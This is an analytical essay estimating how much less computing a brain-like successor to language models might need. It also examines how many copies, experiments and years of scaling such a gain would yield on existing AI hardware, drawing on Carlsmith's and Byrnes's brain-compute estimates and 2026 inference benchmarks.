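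Language models can now help with this kind of programming. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about every month. So a translation that would once have taken a specialist team a year might now take much less time, once a company believed the method was worth it.

That belief could come early. Neural networks needed so much calculation that nobody could see how good they were until they ran on suitable chips. A successor that needs very little calculation could show impressive results even while running inefficiently on a CPU or a small part of a GPU. The whole industry would then work on the translation. The years that Byrnes's commenter had in mind seem more likely to come before such a demonstration, when hardly anyone would be paying attention, than after it.

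### Copying the brain more closely

Some possible successors would be harder to run efficiently on existing chips. In a spiking neural network, the artificial neurons send brief pulses, as real ones do, and in principle need no computation while they are silent, which is most of the time. But the simplest way to run such a network on a GPU is to update every neuron at every time step, whether or not it has fired, which loses much of the saving. Intel and others have built "neuromorphic" chips that calculate only when a pulse arrives, but very few exist, so a method that depended on them would have to wait for manufacturers to make more.

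Large brain simulations give some idea of how much computing power it takes to follow biology closely. In 2025, a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated the whole cortex of a mouse, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Each second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute. Fugaku uses CPUs, but brain simulations can be slow on GPUs too. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai used more than 10,000 GPUs to simulate a network with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and it ran roughly 65 to 120 times slower than real time.

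Simulations like these are designed to reproduce the activity of neurons, not to do useful work with as little calculation as possible. If human-level AI required them, today's hardware would support only a few very slow minds, and there would be almost no overhang. But Byrnes expects researchers to discover the cortex's learning algorithm and write it in whatever form runs best on a computer. The slowdowns are good evidence against a sudden jump from copying the brain in detail, but little evidence about whether such an algorithm could produce one.

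### Systems that keep learning

Another mismatch could affect even a method made entirely of matrix multiplications. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so all its users can share them. The chip fetches each weight once and applies it to hundreds of conversations at the same time, which keeps its arithmetic circuits busy.

Several of the proposed successors to language models would keep learning as they work, as people do. If a system learns by changing its own weights, two copies doing different work soon stop being identical. Each then needs its own weights in memory, and the chip can no longer read a weight once and use it for every user. Nvidia's B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold two separately learning copies of a system with 70 billion one-byte weights. Its memory delivers 8 trillion bytes a second, enough to read all of one copy's weights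 about 114 times a second, or each of the two copies' weights 57 times. If each reading served just one step of thought, the copies would use less than 1 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

Designers could reduce the memory each copy needs. If learning changes only a small part of the system, each copy could store its own changes and share the rest. The copies could also periodically pool what they have learned and return to a common set of weights, which would give each one the experience of all the others. A much smaller system would help too, and Byrnes's guess that human-level AI could fit on one gaming card implies a fairly small one. Without a remedy like these, memory would limit the number of copies long before arithmetic did, so a count in H100-equivalents, which measures only arithmetic, would greatly overstate how many copies the existing chips could run.

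## How much less computing could a successor need?

Nobody can measure the efficiency gain g of an undiscovered method. The main reason to think the gain could be large is the human brain, which can learn almost any intellectual job and runs on about 20 watts.

The brain's power use is a poor guide to g, which has to be estimated by counting operations. The largest AI data centers draw roughly 800 watts for each H100-equivalent, so a brain, at 20 watts, uses about a fortieth as much power as one chip. But neurons and transistors use energy in very different ways. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at that limit an ideal computer could perform about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on 20 watts, millions of times more than an H100. A brain might therefore be doing an enormous amount of calculation with very little energy.

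### Counting the brain's operations

Most of this debate starts from an estimate in Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task a brain can, given the right software.

He relies most on counting the signals between neurons, a method he also explains in his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). Neurons send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which reach other neurons at junctions called synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times per second. Multiplying the two gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second.

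Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One operation is enough for a simple model in which a spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's activity, and the higher figure allows for complications. He allows another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of the 10¹¹ neurons to compute whether it fires, which gives the same total range. Learning might fit within that range too, though he is less sure.

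Joe Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, and he puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10 percent. His best guess is about half the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, so one chip would be able to do enough raw arithmetic to match a brain.

As a check, Carlsmith looked at image recognition. The network EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognize about ten pictures a second. He scaled up from these figures by guessing what share of the brain does comparable work and how far the network falls short of human vision. This gave 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, almost the same range, but he calls both guesses "very made-up", so the agreement is weak evidence.

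These are estimates of how much computing would be enough. Carlsmith compares making them to counting the bricks in an old bridge, from which a builder could learn how many bricks are enough but not the fewest that would work. The neuroscience is also far from settled. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote his report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

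### The cost of a childhood

Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds. At Carlsmith's best guess, a brain that grows from birth to adulthood therefore uses

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 6.3 × 10⁸ s ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 800 times as much. The ratio depends heavily on the estimate for the brain:

| Brain's computing power (FLOP/s) | FLOP in 20 years | Grok 4's training compute divided by this |
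|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6 × 10²¹ | 80,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | 800 |
| 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 8 |
| 10²¹ | 6 × 10²⁹ | 0.0008 |

The largest training runs of late 2026 are probably about ten times bigger than Grok 4's, and another rough estimate gives a similar size. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that frontier models have around 5 trillion parameters (weights) and are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a run on 100 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or less if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do.

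These ratios equal g only if a childhood and a training run produce the same result, but a twenty-year-old knows a language or two and the beginnings of one trade, while a frontier model can answer expert questions in hundreds of fields. If a developer had to raise a hundred learners to cover a hundred professions, the total at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the advantage over Grok 4 would fall from 800 to 8. The learners could share their early years or pool what they learned, so the real advantage would probably be between 8 and 800.

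### Byrnes's estimate: one gaming card

Byrnes expects human-level AI to need much less computing than Carlsmith's best guess implies. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to train it from scratch as well as to run it at human speed. He expects training to take 1,000 times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Byrnes's figure is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is 25,000 times less than Grok 4's training took.

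The card Byrnes has in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ ordinary FLOP/s. At that speed, 2 × 10²² FLOP would take more than seven years. In low-precision matrix multiplication, the card can perform close to 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the training would take about eight months. This fits his remark that someone with only one card might need many months. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which would finish in 12 days at full 8-bit speed. His numbers are consistent only if the new method consists mostly of low-precision matrix multiplication, which these chips do best.

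He gives his reasons in an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). It starts from Carlsmith's calculation and uses the lower figure at each step: 10¹⁴ synapses, a low spiking rate and one operation per spike. The result is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

Byrnes would cut the computing needed by perhaps another factor of 100 because programmers wouldn't have to simulate neurons, though he admits he doesn't justify the number. A laptop can multiply two numbers in an instant, but it would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. He later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at 3 megahertz. Software that imitated the console almost perfectly strained a 3-gigahertz PC, but rougher imitations had played the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

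Memory could be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which an RTX 4090 could read through 100 times a second. Then a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word, and he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes but kept his overall conclusion. Ten H100s could easily hold 100 gigabytes, but the RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so the claim that a single card would be enough looks weaker than it did.

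The estimate is boldest about training. A human brain does about 20 times as much computation growing from a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer as it does in one year of engineering work. Byrnes cites an estimate that the same ratio for today's AI systems is several hundred million. He has no good explanation for the difference and mostly attributes it to different algorithms. His figure for running an AI, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, is only ten times lower than Carlsmith's best guess. Most of his disagreement with people who expect AI to need huge data centers is therefore about how much experience a system needs.

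Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that one PC with an RTX 4090 would be enough to run human-level AI that people had been improving for about three years. The first version could need much more computing power. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 people answered a similar question about the requirement five years after the first demonstration. Their median was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 3,000 times Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴. Byrnes thinks that if he is badly wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and use more computing power instead.

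### Less data can mean more computing

The brain's small need for data doesn't prove that a successor would need little compute, though people often mention it as if it did. In a comparison by Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while a frontier model trained on 100 trillion tokens gets 500,000 times as many.

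Patel argues that bigger models of the present kind can't close this gap. In 2022, DeepMind researchers fitted the error a language model makes in predicting text to the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, a developer who divides compute optimally between size and data ends up with a size term, A/N^α, about 0.8 times as large as the data term, B/D^β. An infinitely large model would remove the size term altogether. The data term could then grow 1.8-fold without increasing the total error, which means the developer could manage with 1.8^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten. To get a factor of thousands, researchers would need a method that follows a different formula.

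Part of the gap comes from comparing unlike things, though. By age twelve, a child's eyes have probably delivered more raw information than the text used to train a frontier language model contains. People also bring old knowledge to new tasks. In a 2018 experiment, players finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but took more than 20 minutes when the experimenters disguised the ladders, monsters and other objects. Language models benefit from earlier learning in the same way and can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example.

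Patel answers some of these objections. He points out that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else, so huge amounts of sensory data can't be essential. Also, a trained programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, whereas AI companies still pay hundreds of experts for examples of each new skill. He is probably right that people learn more from each example than AI does, even if the true factor is well below 500,000.

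Better learning from each example saves compute only if the extra calculation per example doesn't cancel the benefit. If a method needs d times less data but does c times more calculation on each item, then

g = d / c.

On the figures above, a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for every word it takes in. If Grok 4 had trained on 100 trillion tokens, it would have used 5 × 10¹² FLOP per token, about 600 times less. So for the brain, d is 500,000, c is about 600 and g is about 800, the same as before.

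Most known ways of reducing data needs have a much worse trade-off between data saved and computing added. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system, beat the average human score across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play. It did so by building a model of each game, planning with that model and repeatedly reusing old experience, all of which takes extra computing for each second of play.

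The trade of more compute for less data is easiest to measure in NanoGPT Slowrun, a public competition in which everyone trains a language model on the same 100 million tokens. Q Labs, the company behind it, allows entrants in the one-hour category 100 times the compute of an ordinary single pass through the data. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's own best result. The researchers made 960 training passes, saved 480 versions of the model along the way, and combined those versions' predictions. The combination predicted new text as well as the competition's reference model would have with 12.9 times as much data.

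To save that data, the models had to process 96 billion tokens, counting every repeat. That is about 74 times as many as a single pass over 1.29 billion fresh tokens would have required. If the two models use the same amount of computing per token, g is therefore about 1/74. Combining many versions also means the finished system needs more computing to run.

The same experiments include one reduction in compute. An older recipe, which trained eight separate models, needed 256 passes to reach a certain accuracy, and the new one needed about 56. A better method can therefore sometimes save both data and compute, although the older recipe was a very wasteful baseline.

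Many AI developers would willingly use more compute to train on less data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out that the supply of web text grows about 3 percent a year, while compute for pre-training grows fourfold. They estimated that with unlimited compute, training on 200 million tokens could match training on 5.17 times as much data. If the startups looking for a successor succeed this way, their system might be extremely capable, but it would still use all the data centers' capacity and leave no overhang.

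### Reasons the gain could be much smaller

A childhood's worth of compute doesn't include the learning that evolution did in advance. Patel answers that the genome is far too small to contain a trained model. It has about 3 billion letters, of which only 1 to 2 percent code for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for the learning process. Byrnes agrees that evolution did some fine-tuning of this kind, but expects that a small team could reproduce it by trial and error.

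If they are right, evolution's computation mostly went into discovering the method, and developers wouldn't have to repeat it in each training run. Even a thousand experimental runs, each equivalent to a human childhood at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Grok 4.

The uncertainty about the brain itself is more serious. Byrnes's *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* responds to the AI researcher Tim Dettmers, who estimated that running the brain's algorithms would take at least 10²¹ FLOP/s, which he considered out of reach this century. If Dettmers is right, copying the brain's method would take over a thousand times more compute than Grok 4. Byrnes considers the question open. Carlsmith's range looks more plausible, but he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored low estimates.

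Even a correct count could mislead, because brains and chips organize their work differently. In a comment under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a reader objects that the brain's activity is too sparse for the dense matrix multiplication that GPUs need, because most synapses are idle at any moment. If each of 10¹⁴ spikes a second required the chip to fetch one byte from memory, an RTX 4090 would run about 100 times slower than real time, since its memory delivers only 10¹² bytes a second. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take more than a thousand H100s. A dense version of the same algorithm could avoid most of these memory demands, but nobody knows whether one exists.

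The first working version may also be far less efficient than the brain. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects early versions to need about 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that would be about as much as Grok 4 used, so the first version would not reduce the compute needed. Byrnes expects researchers to do most of this efficiency work earlier, as with the translation to GPUs, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run that a few months of programming could shorten to weeks.

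### Three values of g

A low, a middle and a high value cover most of this disagreement. Each compares the new method with Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and rounds the ratio for one estimate of the brain:

| | g | Compute to train | Compute to run at human speed | Estimate of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Top of Carlsmith's range |
| Middle | 1,000 | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Carlsmith's best guess |
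| High | 100,000 | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 10¹³ FLOP/s | Bottom of Carlsmith's range |

The low value would follow if the brain does more calculation than Carlsmith's best guess, or if that guess is right but the new method wastes 99 percent of its compute. The second case seems quite likely for an early version. A developer who had to train many separate specialists would also get a gain of about this size.

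To reach the middle value, researchers would have to match the brain's efficiency in training, or come within a factor of ten of it if the comparison is with the larger runs of late 2026. No known method does this. But nothing in the physics of chips rules out such a method, and the brain shows that one is possible if Carlsmith's best guess is about right.

The high value is four times Byrnes's figure if the comparison is with Grok 4, and somewhat below it if the comparison is with a run ten times larger. It is correct only if Byrnes is right about almost everything, including the low count of operations, the small amount of experience and a form of the algorithm that suits existing chips. The chance of that is perhaps one in ten, given that a brain-like successor arrives. The low value is the most likely of the three for a first version. There is also a substantial chance that g is 1 or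 less, as it would be if the successor achieved its sample efficiency by using more compute.

All three values are based on the assumptions that the finished system is about as useful as the language model it replaces, that the chips run it near full speed, and that language models don't become more efficient. But developers keep reducing the compute that language models need for a given result, so the same successor would offer a smaller gain if it arrived in ten years.

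The gains apply to training and should not be assumed for inference. Producing one token takes about two operations for each parameter in use, so a model with 5 trillion parameters needs at most 10¹³ FLOP per token. At 50 tokens a second, that is 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, half of Carlsmith's best guess for a brain. Byrnes made a similar comparison with his own lower figure for the brain and found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did about ten times more thinking per operation than the brain. At the middle value, a successor would take a thousandth as much computing to train as Grok 4 but no less to run, unless it could finish a job in far fewer steps.

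## What would a large efficiency gain do on the hardware already built?

A developer could spend an efficiency gain in five main ways, some of which need cheaper training and others cheaper inference:

| Use of the gain | What must become cheaper | When the benefit arrives |
|---|---|---|
| More copies | Inference | As soon as one trained system exists |
| Faster copies | Inference | As soon as one trained system exists |
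| More experiments | Training | Within hours to weeks |
| A larger model | Training | After a new training run |
| Longer training | Training | After the extra training |

Training a new model at the largest scale takes months. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many copies of a first AGI could exist, finds that training runs commonly last about 100 days and that no leading model has trained for more than 180. Epoch AI reports that training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but expects runs longer than about nine months to be a poor use of money.

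### More copies

A simple calculation shows how many copies of a model its training cluster can run on the day training ends. In 2024, Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s. One H100 could produce about 2,000 tokens a second with a model of that size. If each copy works at 40 tokens a second, the cluster can run

24,000 × 2,000 / 40 = 1,200,000 copies.

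*Counting AGIs* collects similar estimates. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, divided his estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by 115 days to get a hardware speed of 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 10¹² FLOP per token, that hardware could run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected a cluster from about 2027 to run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

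The numbers are this large because language models train on so much text. Each token takes about three times as much computing in training as in running. If training on D tokens lasts T seconds, and each copy then produces v tokens a second, the same chips can run

copies = 3D / (T × v),

assuming that they work equally efficiently at both jobs. The size of the model cancels out. With 100 trillion tokens, 100 days and 40 tokens a second, the formula gives about 870,000 copies.

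If a successor learned from as little experience as a person does, the hardware used to train it could run far fewer copies afterwards. Suppose it used computing power at the same rate while learning and while working. To fit 20 years of learning into 100 days, its developer would need enough hardware to run 73 copies at human speed, and could run only that many once training ended. To run millions, the developer would have to take over data centers built for language models, which is the case the overhang argument describes.

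Colossus 2, the largest of those data centers, has a peak speed of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. At Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that would be enough for 3 million copies. It would be enough for 30,000 at the low value of g and 300 million at the high value. In practice the numbers would probably be about ten times lower, because chips seldom run near their peak speed when they serve users. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes they reach 5 to 30 percent of peak speed.

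### How far memory reduces the number

All these estimates treat arithmetic as the limit, but copies also need memory. They can share one set of weights, but each needs its own cache, which stores what it has read and written so far. Suppose AGI required a model with 100 trillion parameters, roughly one for each synapse in a human brain, and each copy's cache were only 1 percent as large as the weights. At one byte per parameter, each cache would take up a terabyte. A million copies would need a million terabytes, more than ten million H100s can hold.

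Large caches also leave the arithmetic circuits idle. To keep an H100 busy, up to a thousand copies of the model must share each reading of the weights, and at a terabyte each, a thousand caches would need a thousand terabytes of memory. Prices in 2024, which averaged over many short requests, suggest a milder problem for that kind of work. Companies charged only about three to five times as much for tokens a model produced as for tokens it read, even though reading keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. The problem would probably be worse for a copy that spends weeks on one project, because it has much more to remember.

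The objection can be checked on a much larger model using measurements from 2026. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Most of the published tests used Nvidia's GB300 chip. Colossus 2 has about as much computing power as 600,000 of these chips.

According to SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*, a GB300 handles 8,047 tokens a second when each user gets 50. Repeating the 2024 calculation with these figures gives about 97 million copies, which is far too many because the 8,047 tokens include text the model reads as well as text it writes. The test replays coding agents' requests, which consist mostly of earlier text that the chip fetches from its cache.

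LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that eight GB300s have room for 12.2 million tokens of cache after loading the model. That would be enough for 122 copies with 100,000 tokens each, or 12 copies using the full million-token window. When LMSYS replayed 48 real coding sessions at once on the eight chips, the total output was 541 tokens a second, or about 11 per session. CoreWeave, a cloud company, ran up to 32 long sessions on 16 GB300s and did not test more.

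| Method of counting | Copies per GB300 | Copies on 600,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens handled, at 50 a second per copy | 161 | 97 million |
| Cache space, 100,000 tokens per copy | 15 | 9 million |
| LMSYS's coding sessions | 6 | 3.6 million |
| CoreWeave's long sessions | 2 | 1.2 million |
| Cache space, 1 million tokens per copy | 1.5 | 0.9 million |

The objection is sound, because memory and the handling of long texts reduce the simple estimate by a factor of 10 to 100. Even so, one site could run at least a million copies of a model 40 times as large as the one in the 2024 calculation.

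Better software can quickly raise the memory limit, as LMSYS's test showed. At first, each of the eight chips stored a full copy of every session's cache, so together they had room for only 1.5 million tokens, and output collapsed at 16 sessions. The engineers then split the cache among the chips, which let the same hardware hold eight times as many tokens.

A model's design also affects how much memory each session needs. According to SGLang's *Kimi K3*, only 24 of the model's 93 layers have a cache that grows with the text, while the rest keep a fixed-size summary. A million-token session therefore takes about 27 gigabytes on a chip. It would take 105 gigabytes if every layer had a growing cache of the same compressed kind, and more than 40 times that if the caches were uncompressed. A successor might need even less memory, or much more if every copy had to store its own changing weights.

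Older chips may contribute much less than their rating in H100-equivalents suggests. By that rating, a GB300 is about 2.5 times as powerful as an H200, which is from Nvidia's previous chip family. But in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, when each user gets 107 tokens a second, a GB300 handles 11,814 tokens a second and an H200 handles 70.

It is harder to say how many workers such copies would equal. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" (range 400,000 to 300 million) on tasks that its models could do. OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A human worker gets through about 240,000 tokens of thought a day, so if a model's token is worth as much as a human's, OpenAI had about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which would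 lower the total to between 2.4 and 24 million. Dividing OpenAI's compute by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain gives only about 100,000.

### Faster copies

Extra copies of an AI can't speed up steps that have to happen one after another. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, adding copies can't make the whole job more than ten times faster. Running each copy faster would shorten that tenth too.

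Adding hardware does little to speed up a single copy of a model. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports 111 tokens a second for one user on eight GB300s and 118 on sixteen. A better method, speculative decoding, helped much more. A small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all together, which raised the speed on sixteen chips to 370 tokens a second. If people think at about 380 words a minute, as Epoch AI assumes, that is roughly 45 times human speed.

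The faster each copy of a model runs, the fewer copies a chip can run at once. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* finds that a GB200, the chip before the GB300, handles 4,579 tokens a second in total when each user gets 50, but only 1,247 when each gets 150. Tripling the speed of each copy therefore cuts the number of copies to one eleventh.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6 percent of its compute. If each copy occupied sixteen GB300s, as in vLLM's fastest test, a million copies would need 16 million chips, with about as much computing power as all the world's AI hardware in late 2026. The number needed could be lower, because sixteen chips can serve several users at a slightly lower speed. But the forecast still depends on a large gain in inference efficiency,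 which it assumes.

A new method that thought in fewer steps would directly make each copy of the AI faster. Doing less arithmetic in each step might not, because other work limits a single copy's speed. LMSYS found that most of Kimi K3's delay came from starting many small calculations and passing results between chips.

### More experiments

An experiment in AI research is usually a small training run, so training that takes less compute allows more experiments on the same chips. At the middle value of g, 1,000, training a system equal to Grok 4 would take 5 × 10²³ FLOP. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for research and development. At 30 percent of peak speed, that half could have done the arithmetic for about 90 such runs a day. With the old method, the same chips would have needed 11 days for one run.

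OpenAI could not finish each of the 90 runs in 16 minutes, because every training step depends on the one before and a run can use only so many chips at once. Each run would have to take days or weeks, with hundreds running in parallel. But researchers who can now test an idea at full scale only a few times a year could do so every day. This would probably be the first use of a training gain to have a noticeable effect.

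Experiments compete with copies of an AI researcher for the same chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that experiments limit AI research today. A lab would therefore do best to leave all the compute to experiments unless the copies had better ideas than the best human researchers. That conclusion is weaker after a large training gain, because once experiments need less compute, a lab can run out of good ideas before it runs out of compute. AI 2027's forecast also favors experiments, giving them 35 percent of the company's compute and the AI researchers 6 percent.

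### How many years of scaling at once?

For a full-size training run on physical compute C, the gain raises effective compute to

E = g × C.

When developers multiply their training compute by r each year, t years of scaling multiply it by rᵗ. A gain of g is worth the same as t years when rᵗ = g, which gives

t = ln(g) / ln(r).

If g is 1,000 and r is 4.5, a common estimate for r in recent years, then t is 6.91 / 1.50, or about 4.6 years. Epoch AI now estimates r at 5, which shortens t to about 4.3 years.

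| g | Years at r = 4.5 | Years at r = 5 | Years at r = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

The last column allows for continued improvement in language-model methods. *Counting AGIs* cites an estimate by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that algorithms were contributing about as much as hardware. If so, effective compute grows by 5 × 5 = 25 times a year, and an efficiency gain is worth half as many years as with hardware growth alone. Kimi K3 is an example of such ordinary progress. Moonshot AI reports that it scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, a gain worth about seven months at r = 5.

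If construction slowed, the same efficiency gain would be equivalent to more years of scaling. *Counting AGIs* projects that electricity will start to limit the largest possible training runs in 2030, at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and that they won't reach 5 × 10³⁰ until about 2038. The largest runs of late 2026 are probably around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so a thousandfold gain would bring them to 5 × 10³⁰ in effective compute, equal to about 12 years of scaling on this projection.

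The developer would still have to choose between a larger model and longer training. For language models, the best choice is to increase model size and training data each by a factor of roughly the square root of the extra compute. A thousandfold gain would then allow a model about 32 times as large, trained on about 32 times as much data. If inference had not become more efficient as well, each copy would need about 32 times as much compute to run, so the same chips could run far fewer copies. Training the same model for longer would avoid that problem. But by DeepMind's 2022 formula, even unlimited data would remove only about 55 percent of the avoidable error in a model that already had a good balance of size and data.

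### Does more effective compute bring more capability?

Returns to compute diminish steadily. With the constants DeepMind's researchers found, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the avoidable part of a language model's error falls in proportion to

C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.15).

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 30 percent of the remaining avoidable error. A tenfold gain leaves 70 percent of it, a 1,000-fold gain 35 percent, and a 100,000-fold gain 17 percent.

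Error in predicting text isn't the same as ability, though. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that a small fall in error can take a model past a threshold where it becomes useful for something new, as when chatbots began to write coherent sentences. In other tasks, extra compute eventually stops helping much. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving little for more compute to improve.

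Years of scaling are also only a rough guide to capability. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Gaining 4.3 years of scaling at once would add about 60 points at the faster rate and 26 at the slower one. Both estimates assume that all of this progress came from more compute, although some came from better methods and data.

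A developer could also run short of data. No one has 32 times as much good text as today's largest models train on. A successor that learned by trial and error would depend less on text, but it would need experience, and some kinds are slow to collect. A simulated robot can practice a thousand times faster than a real one, but a drug trial takes as long as the patients take to respond. Millions of deployed copies could gather experience in parallel and share it, but they would first have to be good enough for people to use.

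Large teams of copies might also add little. Running a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 together never produced anything like a model several generations ahead, and early systems for combining their answers brought only modest improvements. A more recent figure comes from OpenAI, where, according to the investor Tunguz, a 40-fold rise in spending on compute brought three times as many hours of work from its AI agents, and people still had to step in during more than half of the longer tasks that succeeded. This is a second-hand account of one company, and systems that need less supervision could do much better. But it suggests that someone running a thousand times as many copies should not expect a thousand times the useful output.

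The new method's advantage might also shrink at larger scales. Effective compute is calculated as if g were the same at every scale. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, makes the same simplification and lists it as a limitation, since an improvement can be worth more at one scale than at another.

A small difference in how fast error falls with compute would greatly change the efficiency gain, g, at large scale. Suppose a successor matches a leading language model with a thousandth of its compute, but from there its error falls as C^(−0.10), while the language model's falls as C^(−0.15). Giving the successor a thousand times more compute would halve its error. The language model would need only 100 times more compute to halve its own, so g would fall from 1,000 to 100. If the successor's exponent were −0.20, g would rise to 10,000. Researchers could measure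 the exponent with a series of small runs before committing a whole data center, as they do with language models. Without that measurement, a striking result from a small system would be weak evidence of what a large one could do.

### Who gains, and in what order?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* separates two effects of any efficiency gain. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance because it costs less. For example, training a program to classify ImageNet photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so those with the most hardware can reach levels nobody has reached before.

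In the paper's example, efficiency improves in stages. A large investor gains a new capability first, a middling company at the next stage, and an individual at the stage after that. By then the large investor has more advanced capabilities. A sudden gain would compress these stages. Suppose a leading developer can train with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a middling one with 5 × 10²⁵, and a small group that rents a thousand H100s for two months with 10²⁴. After a thousandfold gain, the small group has 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, twice what Grok 4 used. The middling developer has 5 × 10²⁸, more than any company has today, and the leader has 5 × 10³⁰. The leader still has 5,000 times as much as the small group, because the gain multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor.

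Many companies could be in the middle position. Epoch AI suggests that second- and third-tier developers, along with companies that run openly available models, probably use much of the AI hardware that the leaders don't. Most of them already have the hardware and engineers to adopt a published method quickly.

All this assumes that everyone learns of the method at the same time. If the small group found it and kept it secret, the group would need a 5,000-fold gain to match what the leaders could do with language models. It would fall short by a factor of five at the middle value of g and be ahead by a factor of twenty at the high value. Any lead would last until one of the large developers worked out the method or bought the group.

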